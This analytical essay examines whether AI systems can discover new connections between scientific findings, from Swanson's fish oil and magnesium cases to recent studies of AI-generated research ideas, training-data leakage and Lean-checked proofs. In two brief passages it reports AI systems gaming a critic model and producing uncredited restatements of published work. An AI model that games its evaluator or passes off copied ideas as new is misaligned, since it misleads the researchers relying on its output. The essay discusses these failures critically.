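Medical researchers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In the 1980s Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, began looking for published findings that implied something new when read together. He called such implications "undiscovered public knowledge" because the findings behind them were publicly available. His work started the field of literature-based discovery, in which researchers look for new hypotheses by combining findings from bodies of literature that do not cite each other.

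### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Raynaud's syndrome restricts blood flow to the extremities. Articles about it reported that patients tend to have thick, viscous blood, and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, tend to clump together. Other articles reported that fish oil contains a fatty acid called EPA, which reduces viscosity and clumping. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) recounts how Swanson combined these findings in 1986 and proposed fish oil as a treatment. No article belonged to both literatures, and neither literature cited the other. Swanson blamed specialisation, since people who study one subject rarely read about the other.

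The amount of text involved was small. In *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines*, Cestnik, Kastrin and colleagues (2025) searched article titles up to November 1985 and found 1,273 on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil. The two sets shared only 27 terms, including the three links Swanson used: blood viscosity, platelet aggregation and vascular reactivity (how readily blood vessels constrict). Anyone who already suspected fish oil could have read the whole list in a minute or two and easily joined the facts, so the hard part was thinking of fish oil.

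A double-blind trial supported the hypothesis in 1989, but little clinical work followed. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) found five papers on both subjects. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's own, and the fourth was the 1989 trial. The fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was a symptom of another disease. Papers in the field often call the hypothesis proved or confirmed, which seems too strong for one positive trial.

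### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. One went through calcium channel blockers, a class of drugs whose effects magnesium partly shares. Others went through epilepsy, inflammation and platelet clumping. Patel gave this example in his 2025 interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo when he asked why language models had not made a single discovery like it.

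But a few publications had already linked magnesium to migraine. In 1973, a German-language article by H. Vosgerau reported that injections of a magnesium compound quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, recalls that a 1967 book had made a similar claim in six sentences, and that two papers from 1985 also mentioned both magnesium and migraine. Other researchers had cited Vosgerau only twice in fifteen years. In the decade after Swanson drew attention to these reports, Vosgerau's article and the two from 1985 received about 57 citations, and nearly all the citing articles also cited Swanson.

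Swanson guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because nobody in 1973 knew how magnesium might affect migraine. If so, Swanson contributed reasons to believe a connection that Vosgerau had already reported. This complicates the second premise of the argument against AI discovery, that the valuable connections are between facts that never appear together. "Migraine" and "magnesium" appeared together in Vosgerau's title. A model trained on that title could have learned the association without learning anything that distinguished it from thousands of others.

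Later research gives the idea some support. *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders* (2018) reports that several studies found lower magnesium in the blood serum, saliva and spinal fluid of people with migraine. The review calls magnesium a proposed treatment, which is more cautious than Patel's remark that supplements had "cured a lot of migraines".

### Starting from one end or from both

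Swanson's reasoning is known as the ABC model. If one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and no article links A to C, then A and C may have an undiscovered connection. In his first case, A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's. The inference has the same form as a two-hop question, with B as the bridge entity.

Most programs that use the model count A and B as linked if the two terms appear in the same title or abstract, so they do not record what the link is. Fish oil would share the term "blood viscosity" with Raynaud's even if it made blood thicker, in which case it might harm patients. The direction of an effect is easy to get wrong. In *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) reverse both of Swanson's findings, saying that blood is thin in Raynaud's and that fish oil thickens it. The two errors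 cancel out, so they still reach Swanson's conclusion.

In closed discovery, a person supplies both A and C, and the program looks for terms that link them, which amounts to checking a proposed connection. In open discovery, the person supplies only one end, usually a disease, and the program has to suggest the other. This is closer to noticing a connection, although a person still chooses the starting point. Arrowsmith, the software Swanson developed with Neil Smalheiser, can do both. But Wren points out that Swanson did not use open discovery for fish oil or magnesium, so his two famous cases are not evidence that a program can suggest the other end.

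Even closed discovery becomes laborious when the literatures are large. Cestnik and colleagues also examined a proposed connection between autism and the enzyme calcineurin, using about 16,000 titles and abstracts. The two literatures shared 46,473 terms, and the researchers who proposed the connection had singled out 13 of them as important, or about one in 3,600.

### Why fish oil ranked 1,025th

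Wren tested how a program performs when it is given only the disease. He used 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main database of medical articles, to build a network of 112,805 diseases, genes, drugs and other items, linking any two that appeared in the same record. He then ranked the items by how many neighbours they shared with Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. When he started from migraine instead, magnesium ranked 166th.

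The main reason is that almost everything in such a network is indirectly connected to almost everything else. The average item had about 190 direct links, and a few had far more. "Blood", for example, appeared in 17.5% of all records. Any disease linked to blood is only two steps away from everything else linked to blood. Having many shared neighbours therefore mostly indicates that a term is general. Terms such as "blood", "development", "females" and "males" tended to rank near the top of Wren's lists.

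Wren tried to correct for this by measuring how specific each link is:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

where P(A) is the probability that a record mentions A. A value of 1 means that A and B appear together as often as they would by chance. He scored each indirect path by the weaker of its two links. In a test on 50 random items, this was much better than counting neighbours at placing the strongest known associations near the top.

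Yet fish oil fell to 1,512th and magnesium to 458th. The migraine drug sumatriptan and symptoms such as nausea and dizziness, which every specialist already connects with migraine, ranked high on the new migraine list. A method that is good at recovering well-known associations may be bad at finding surprising ones. Thilakaratne and colleagues similarly criticize most systems in the field for ranking candidates by some kind of similarity, and so detecting only incremental discoveries.

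Fish oil's rank of 1,025th is statistically respectable because Wren's lists covered most of the network, which put it in about the top 2%. But that rank is little help to a researcher who can investigate only ten candidates. The lists also included already known connections, and Wren warned against judging a method only by whether it reproduces Swanson's hypotheses.

### Better ranks and how researchers got them

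Ten years later, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, ranked fish oil 45th and magnesium first, using only articles from before Swanson's discoveries. They began with the 1,852 indexing terms that appeared alongside Raynaud's and trained a classifier to remove the uninformative ones. One input was whether a term appeared in the same sentence as the disease and a word such as "increase" or "aggravate". The 80 training examples came from a third Swanson hypothesis, about Alzheimer's disease and the drug indomethacin, so the classifier had not been trained on the test cases.

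The researchers also narrowed the search themselves. Linking terms had to be things like bodily functions or disease processes, and the final candidates had to be elements, ions, isotopes, vitamins or lipids. They took these categories from two earlier teams that had reproduced the same discoveries. These were the ranks under the stricter of their two scoring rules:

| Method | Rank of fish oil | Rank of magnesium |
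|---|---|---|
| All linking terms | 128 | 4 |
| Classifier only | 105 | 2 |
| Chosen categories of linking term only | 96 | 5 |
| Both | 45 | 1 |

Magnesium ranked fourth even with all linking terms included, so the classifier explains very little of the improvement over Wren's rank of 166th. The choice of candidates probably explains much more, because a list of dietary substances leaves out the genes, symptoms and general terms that crowded Wren's list. Knowing to search only dietary substances is already a good part of the discovery. For fish oil, the classifier helped about as much as the categories did, and the classifier's part of the gain did not come from tuning on the answer.

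The top of each list was still of little use to a doctor. Carbon tied with magnesium for first place on the migraine list and came first on the Raynaud's list, ahead of fatty acids and nitrogen.

Newer reproductions depend on similar choices. When Cestnik and colleagues repeated the search for migraine treatments, they reduced 1,812 subject headings to 116 by category, then selected three for further investigation: constriction of blood vessels, platelet aggregation and a wave of brain activity called spreading cortical depression. All three were among Swanson's links. This left ten candidates, with calcium and magnesium at the top. Cestnik's team set calcium aside because articles already connected it with migraine. They said no earlier reports had covered magnesium and migraine together, although Swanson had cited four.

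In the autism example, an expert picked three terms from a list of 495, where they ranked 37th, 38th and 377th. The expert then picked calcineurin, which ranked 18th on a second list. A program that kept only the top ten terms at each step would have missed all four.

### How many bad pairs a good filter lets through

A program that considers every pair among 30,000 concepts has about 450 million pairs to assess. Nobody knows what share of them are worth pursuing, but if it is one in 100,000, there are 4,500 good pairs. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the good pairs and passes only 1% of the others, which would be impressive by the standards of most medical tests. It would keep 4,050 good pairs and about 4.5 million bad ones, so only about one in 1,100 of the pairs it kept would be good. An expert who spent an hour on each would need more than 2,000 working years to review them all.

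Catching more of the good pairs hardly helps. Even a filter that caught all of them would leave one good pair in about 1,000. What matters is how many bad pairs get through:

| Share of bad pairs that pass | Pairs left to review | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 454,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 8,600 | 1 in 2 |

Two filters applied in sequence could reach the third row if each passed 1% of bad pairs and their mistakes were unrelated. The second condition is hard to meet because an idea that sounds plausible to one model will probably sound plausible to another.

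Open discovery for a single disease reduces the work to about 30,000 pairs, but it doesn't improve the odds that a pair is good. The filter passes about 300 bad pairs, and the average concept has only 0.3 good partners, so most diseases would have none. The odds improve only if someone chooses the disease or the type of candidate well, as Cheng and colleagues did with dietary substances.

The lack of a known connection is not much of a clue either. Swanson counted more than 300 million possible pairs of a disease and a substance in the index of medical terms. In a pilot study, he paired 47 diseases with 18 substances, nearly all chosen at random, and searched for articles about each of the 846 pairs. He found none for 789 of them (93%). Most of these pairs presumably have no connection worth writing about.

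### Testing methods on the same few cases

Researchers in this field have often judged new methods by whether they can reproduce Swanson's discoveries. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, explains that clinical researchers had independently supported much of his work, and that the field had agreed on no other criterion except expert opinion. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* (2015) uses fish oil, magnesium and indomethacin as test cases, and Cestnik and colleagues still describe fish oil as the most common baseline.

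Rediscovering Swanson's findings is a weak test. A developer who knows the answer can keep adjusting the filters until it appears, even without meaning to. Two or three successes also don't show how many worthless suggestions came with them. The problem is worse for language models because their training data almost certainly includes descriptions of Swanson's work, so a model that suggests fish oil for Raynaud's may only be repeating what he found.

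Bekhuis proposed testing systems on other discoveries, using only the literature from before each one. This is a form of time-split test, in which a system gets material from before a certain date and has to predict later findings. Time-split tests provide far more test cases, but they reward systems for predicting what researchers went on to publish, which may not be true or important. They also count a good idea as a failure if nobody has pursued it yet.

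The most convincing test is to try a new suggestion in an experiment, which requires finding an interested experimenter. Marc Weeber and colleagues, for example, used their system to suggest that thalidomide might help with four more conditions, including chronic hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis. A text-mining program can generate such suggestions much faster than anyone can test them in clinical trials.

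### What language models have changed

Older systems reduce an article to a list of terms. A language model can also extract how the terms are related, such as whether fish oil thickens or thins the blood. In a June 2025 survey, Kastrin and colleagues describe systems that use language models to extract these relationships, and others that write out a whole hypothesis with its context instead of naming two concepts. Language models may also make the method usable outside medicine, where few fields have a standard index of terms. But the survey still lists scale and validation as unsolved problems for this approach.

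In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) divide discovery into two steps, choosing which earlier papers to build on and forming a new idea from them, and test only the second. They collected about 17,800 papers in eight fields, from physics to economics. For each paper, a language model identified two earlier papers whose ideas the new paper combined. Other models then had to predict the new paper's main insight from summaries of the two earlier papers. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

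Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which roughly means it found the right topic but missed the central contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well. He-Yueya and colleagues trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predictions closer to the real insight. After training, it scored about a third higher than Gemini 3 Pro. The training examples all came from research on language processing, yet the model also improved in the other fields.

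The models did poorly even though they had both papers, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the lesson of the fish oil case. Two papers can lead to many good ideas, and the test only credits ideas that resemble the published one, so a low score doesn't mean that a model's idea was bad. Part of what the small model learned in training may be how the reference insights are usually phrased. In a small comparison, human raters did find its ideas clearer than those of the untrained version. Gemini 3 Pro is now about a year old, so current models may do better.

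The insights in this test are also harder to reach than Swanson's. His required a reader to see that a substance that thins the blood might help people whose blood is too thick, whereas a new research method may require several ideas that neither earlier paper contains. Combining facts is easy when a short chain of reasoning connects them, but it can be hard when the discovery also depends on new ideas.

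### Sampling pairs at random

In Gwern's proposed daydreaming loop, one model links random pairs of concepts and a critic model grades the results, so no person has to choose either concept. Gwern argues that pairs are enough because the loop can later combine a stored result with a third concept. Each success also creates new pairs to try, so the supply of ideas need not run out. The loop may have to retry old pairs, since a pair that once looked useless can become interesting after the system has learned more.

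Gwern guessed that the search might cost up to twenty times as much as the useful work, but the figures for 30,000 concepts suggest that generating ideas may not be the main expense. If one pair in 100,000 is good and the critic recognizes 90% of good pairs, the loop must try about 111,000 pairs for each good one it keeps. At one cent a pair, that would cost about $1,100. But the critic would also pass about 1,100 bad ideas, and if an expert paid $100 an hour spent an hour on each, reviewing them would cost about $110,000. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that a better critic would save more money than a cheaper generator.

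The essay also warns that a loop that tries enough pairs will eventually find ideas that score well because of weaknesses in the critic. Gwern suggests that outside review might be needed before the system stores a result.

Gwern also suggested that a company could recover the cost by running the loop privately and training smaller, cheaper models on the results. Competitors would struggle to copy those results by questioning the models, because they would not know what to ask.

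Sean Goedecke, a software developer, tried to build the loop but had trouble with the first step. When he repeatedly asked a model for a fact, its answers kept coming from the same small set. He ended up asking Claude Opus for twenty facts at a time about one discipline after another and combining the lists by hand. The loop produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising, but he abandoned the project. His difficulty suggests that a program can't easily draw random facts from a model. Sampling from a database of articles would avoid this problem.

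A commenter on Gwern's essay argued that language models fail to find such links because of a practical limitation, not a fundamental one. Goedecke's partial success fits that view, but it is weak evidence because it consists of a few promising ideas that nobody tested.

### Whether people notice such links

Scott Alexander replied to Patel that people can't do this either. His example was the English words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", which all come from an old root to do with luck or chance. Most English speakers know all four and never connect them until they read an etymological dictionary, and then the connection seems obvious. Alexander described this as the difference between figuring something out and checking it. He added that checking can also go wrong, since many words look related but are not.

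Patel replied with the work of the archaeologist David Anthony. Languages in India and Europe have related words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse". Wheels and carts are only about 6,000 years old, so Anthony inferred that these languages came from a common source spoken around that time or later. Genetic evidence about a people called the Yamnaya supported him about a decade later. Alexander thought that Anthony had probably considered the subject for years, had a good sense of where to look, and at some point happened to have the right words in mind together. He doubted that Anthony had searched through everything he knew.

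Both are probably right. People do find such connections, but any one person finds very few, and the successes become famous while nobody counts the failures. A fair comparison would measure how many good and bad connections people and models propose for the same effort. The word example may also make people look worse than they are, because most speakers have no reason to care where "perhaps" comes from, unlike a doctor looking for a treatment for a patient in pain.

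Alexander thought an AI agent could search for related words by comparing every combination and noting the similar ones on a scratch pad. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this. He expected there to be too many combinations for the models of the time to handle unless they had better rules of thumb for choosing among them. He compared this to chess engines, which also face too many possible moves and learn which ones are worth considering.

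In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo offered a different explanation, that models may be bad at making connections simply because ordinary training gives them little reward for it. He thought a suitable training task would be very hard to build. He-Yueya and colleagues have since built one for combining two papers, and their small model improved considerably. But they supplied both papers every time, so the model had no practice in choosing which papers to combine.

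## Studies of research ideas and predictions produced by AI

When a model is asked for a new research idea and given only a topic, it has to make more of the choices itself. The result is hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers have asked experts to rate such ideas, paid people to carry them out, and searched the literature for earlier versions of them. Others avoid the problem by asking models to predict existing papers that the models, in theory, have not seen.

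### Expert ratings of untested ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known early comparison of human and AI research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, to write one idea each on topics such as coding or factual accuracy. A program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing where they came from.

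The program searched for papers on the topic and put ten, drawn at random from the best matches, into each request to Claude for ideas. It collected 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and had Claude compare the rest in pairs to find the best.

On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the program's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in three kinds of test. The program's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance.

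The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The ratings were also very noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to distinguish the other group's top quarter of ideas from its bottom quarter. This worked 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for novelty and excitement and had almost no relation to their scores for feasibility, so an idea could do well by sounding new.

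Only about 200 of the program's 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though each prompt listed the titles of the earlier ideas and told Claude to avoid repeating them. The share of new ideas fell with every batch.

Goedecke had the same trouble when he asked a model for random facts. This program drew random papers from a database, which might have avoided the problem, but its ideas still converged. However, the papers all concerned one narrow topic, so this is a weak test of pairing ideas from remote fields.

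Automated judges did no better, and the best of the five tested agreed with the experts' ranking 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the experts' own scores. Even so, a program that searches millions of pairs needs a judge that rejects nearly all the bad ones, and a judge this close to chance would reject bad ideas hardly more often than good ones.

### What happened when people did the work

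*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the first study's ratings held once the ideas were carried out. It randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the program, to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from people and which from the program.

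| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance.

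Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. In the first study, the 24 AI ideas averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while all the program's ideas averaged about 5.5. A group of ideas that happens to receive generous ratings once will usually score lower the next time, even if the ideas have not changed. This might account for half a point of the 1.9-point drop in effectiveness, but it would leave most of the drop unexplained.

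The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. Reviewers tend to assume that a proposed method will work, but they can check whether it did once they read the finished paper. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The program also tended to propose expensive studies with human raters. The researchers replaced these with automatic scoring in six projects, and leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

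Scores given before the work was done were mostly a poor guide to scores given afterward. Among the AI ideas, the ones that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less once the results were in. This is a problem for any system that proposes connections and keeps the ones that sound best, whether a model or a person judges them. However, both studies covered only new ways of prompting language models, and a proposed link between a drug and a disease might be easier or harder to judge before it is tested.

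### How many of the ideas already existed

Reviewers can also call an idea novel because they don't know the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Most were new proposals generated with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' program. The others were examples that earlier teams had published to show what their systems could do, including ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up.

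The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches an existing one step for step). A 4 meant that much of the method mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) received a 4 or 5 that the earlier papers' authors confirmed. The share was 36% with the cases where those authors could not be reached included. Only two documents received a 1.

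One published example from Si and colleagues' first study proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The method matched one in a 2023 paper part by part, and the "resonance graph" was the paper's weighted adjacency matrix under another name. The proposal had passed the program's own originality check, and its reviewers had not noticed the match.

These figures may be too high, because experts who are told to look for copying may see too much of it. In four cases, the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also had no comparison group of human proposals, which might overlap with earlier work more than their writers realise.

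This finding matters for whether AI can make connections that nobody has written down, because a model can restate a published idea by rewording one source, without combining anything. High novelty ratings therefore can't show that a model joined separate facts unless someone has also searched for the source. The documents that scored 5, which made up 14% of the total after confirmation, are the clearer evidence of repetition. A document that scored 4 mixes two or three earlier works. It may be poor scholarship if it cites none of them, but the combination itself could be new. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, for example, consisted entirely of other people's findings.

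Finding the source turned out to be the hard part of checking. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then tested whether models could detect the copying:

| What the model received | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51% | 69% |
| The proposal alone | 1% | 33% |

GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the disguised versions. But both models usually recognised a match when given both texts but often failed when they had to find the second one. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 cases the researchers tried. A failed search is therefore only modest evidence that an idea is new, which weakens stories like the one Demski relayed about the chemist who could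 not find a model's suggestion anywhere online.

### Predicting what a later paper found

Time-split tests judge ideas against published results instead of opinions. BrainBench, which a team led by Xiaoliang Luo described in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, is an early example. Models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a real study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the original. The models did better, which suggests that they had learned a good deal about which results are plausible. However, they only had to recognize the correct finding, not think of the experiment or the hypothesis behind it.

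GIANTS tests a harder task, in which a model has to write a later paper's main insight from summaries of two earlier ones. He-Yueya and colleagues trained their small model on 10,335 papers from before July 2023 and tested it on 7,504 later ones. It scored about a third higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and kept that lead on the 5,294 test papers whose two sources had not appeared in its training examples. It had therefore learned something more general than which insights follow from particular papers.

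They also checked the ideas with a model that other researchers had trained to predict which of two abstracts would attract more citations. It ranked the trained model's ideas above those of the untrained version 68% of the time. Citations are an imperfect sign of quality, and neither test shows that any of the ideas would work.

The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and the untrained small model. He-Yueya and colleagues infer that the skill does not simply grow with a model's size, though they base this on only a few models.

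The larger limitation is hindsight, since a language model picked the two source papers by reading the finished one. A collection of 10,000 papers contains about 50 million pairs, and a good score would be weak evidence that a model could have found the right pair on its own.

### When a prediction is really a memory

Another weakness of the July 2023 split is that it applies only to the extra training He-Yueya and colleagues gave their own model. The models they started from and those they compared it with had already been trained on large collections of text, which may well have included some of the test papers. If so, this seems to have helped them little, since their scores were low. In other tests, training on the test material could easily produce an impressive result.

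*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 requires a forecast only if the model's training text ends before the answer was known. Otherwise the model may just recall the outcome, a problem researchers call leakage.

A small amount of leakage can swamp a rare ability. Suppose that a model remembers a share m of the discoveries in a test and can work out a share a of the others. Its score will be

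m + (1 − m)a.

If a model remembers 20% of the answers and can work out 5% of the rest, it scores 24%, and five out of six of its apparent discoveries come from memory. Someone who reads only the score would think the model is almost five times as good at discovery as it is.

Telling the model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not solve this. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after the cutoff. Giving them a search engine creates another way for later information to leak in, because date filters rely on unreliable publication dates.

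A developer's stated training cutoff may also be inaccurate. *OracleProto* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's effective cutoff can vary by topic or source. *Re-Search* (2026), which tests how models develop research ideas, includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its developer gives a cutoff of about May 2025, but an outside audit put it at July 2025. A test that uses papers from immediately after the stated date could therefore include papers in the model's training data.

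One way to look for leakage is to compare a model's results on papers from before and after its cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with AI agents working through research problems taken from 30 papers. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers. This may be because they failed to extend their knowledge to new science, as the study concludes, but leakage could also have inflated the scores on the earlier papers, or the later papers could have relied on recent methods that the models had never read about. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* points out that a model's legitimate knowledge also changes with distance from its cutoff, so a drop cannot be attributed to memory alone.

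### Models that have read only old text

The most direct remedy is to train a model from scratch on text written before a chosen year. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Several teams have since built such models.

The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing such models on later inventions, including the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they report no results for these. They did run a more modest test of whether talkie could go beyond its training text, by showing it a few example programs in Python,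 a modern programming language. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the function that decoded it. Its answer differed from the example only in having a minus sign in place of a plus, and all the programs it got right were about that simple.

Keeping later knowledge out was difficult even here. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues point to misdated documents and to old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Newer scanning software can also insert modern facts when it misreads a page. Training the model to hold a conversation can introduce more, because the developers used current Claude models to grade talkie's replies and to talk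 with it.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a model of 7 billion parameters. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from 54 billion tokens of text. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they limited its answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the". The model assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, while a modern Llama model shows little difference. This is good evidence that the cutoff works overall, but it doesn't rule out a few leaked facts, which may be enough to invalidate a test of whether the model can make a particular discovery.

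*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by *Nature*, describes an attempt at rediscovery by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. He described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the elevator thought experiment that had helped Einstein. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop this further. Most of its attempts failed.

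This is weak evidence about what language models can discover, because these models struggle even with school science and so were unlikely to find relativity. Luo and colleagues gave several of them a set of easy school science questions. A model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900 got 37% right, TypewriterLM 43% and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, the small modern model that He-Yueya and colleagues started from. Some of the questions would be unfair to a reader from 1900.

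Relativity is also a poor example of joining scattered facts. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that advances of this kind start from a few observations that don't fit existing theory and require an explanation nobody has proposed before. A model that failed to produce such an explanation could still connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. A model trained on text up to 1985 would be a much better test of discoveries like Swanson's, and it would have far more scientific writing to learn from.

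*SciTBERT* (2026) describes 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text available by the end of that year. Each model's list of word fragments also comes only from text of the period. But these are small models that learn by filling in missing words, and they can't write out a hypothesis or reason about it.

Researchers therefore have to choose between models that are too weak to be informative and strong ones whose training data may already contain the answer. More old text would help somewhat. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is still far behind the models of 2026. The alternative is to ask today's best models about results that nobody has yet, and wait for those results. This rules out leakage,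 but the wait could be years for many scientific questions.

### How much each test left to the model

These studies differ a good deal in how much of the connection people supplied:

| Test | Main models | What the model received | Closest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, both studies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A topic and a search tool | Noticing, within a topic |
| Gupta and Pruthi, detection test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | A proposal, sometimes with its source | Checking |
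| BrainBench | Models from 2024 or earlier | Two versions of a result | Checking |
| GIANTS | Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-4B | The two papers to combine | Answering |
| Machina Mirabilis | A model trained on pre-1900 text | The key observations and a thought experiment | Answering |

None of the tests had a model read widely and report a connection it noticed unprompted. Only Si and colleagues' studies came close, and even there a person chose the topic and asked for an idea.

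The evidence on noticing also comes from an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from June 2024. Its tendency to repeat itself and restate published work may not carry over to current models, which are far more capable and can spend hours checking their ideas against the literature. Gemini 3 Pro is more recent, but Google has since released stronger models. The difficulty experts had in judging ideas on paper is less likely to have changed, because it concerns the experts themselves. Better models will produce more ideas that sound good, and those ideas will still need to be tested.

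## AI results in mathematics and computer science

Good ideas are much easier to tell from ones that only sound good in mathematics than in medicine. Swanson waited three years for a trial of fish oil, and one trial could not settle the matter. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files, rechecking them with Lean's own checker, and checking the theorems with a second, independently written program. Rubinstein finished the next day and found no errors.

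The proof checker Lean accepts practically no false proofs, so a model can fail most of the time and still be useful. A filter that accepts even 1% of bad ideas can leave a thousand bad ones for every good one if good ideas are rare enough.

Mathematicians can check some answers without a formal proof. One example comes from elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A simple geometric rule can often generate infinitely many solutions in fractions from a few known ones. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite set. In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. A program can easily check such a claim by verifying that the listed solutions satisfy the equation and are independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes the search for curves of large rank among its open problems.

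Lean checks only the formal statement, which may differ from what mathematicians had in mind. That was not a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's standard library already contained a statement of it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. Readers therefore can't rely on the written proof to learn why the theorem is true. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is new.

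### Forgotten solutions and new ones

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Other people had already published solutions, but Binder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the problems were so obscure that few people had realized this. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website about Erdős's problems, had listed them as open only because he knew of no solution.

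The search was still useful. The answer to one of Erdős's questions can be a theorem in a paper that doesn't mention him, so finding it may require recognizing that two differently worded statements are equivalent. Swanson did something similar for Vosgerau's forgotten article on magnesium. But this kind of search recovers a connection that somebody had already made or nearly made.

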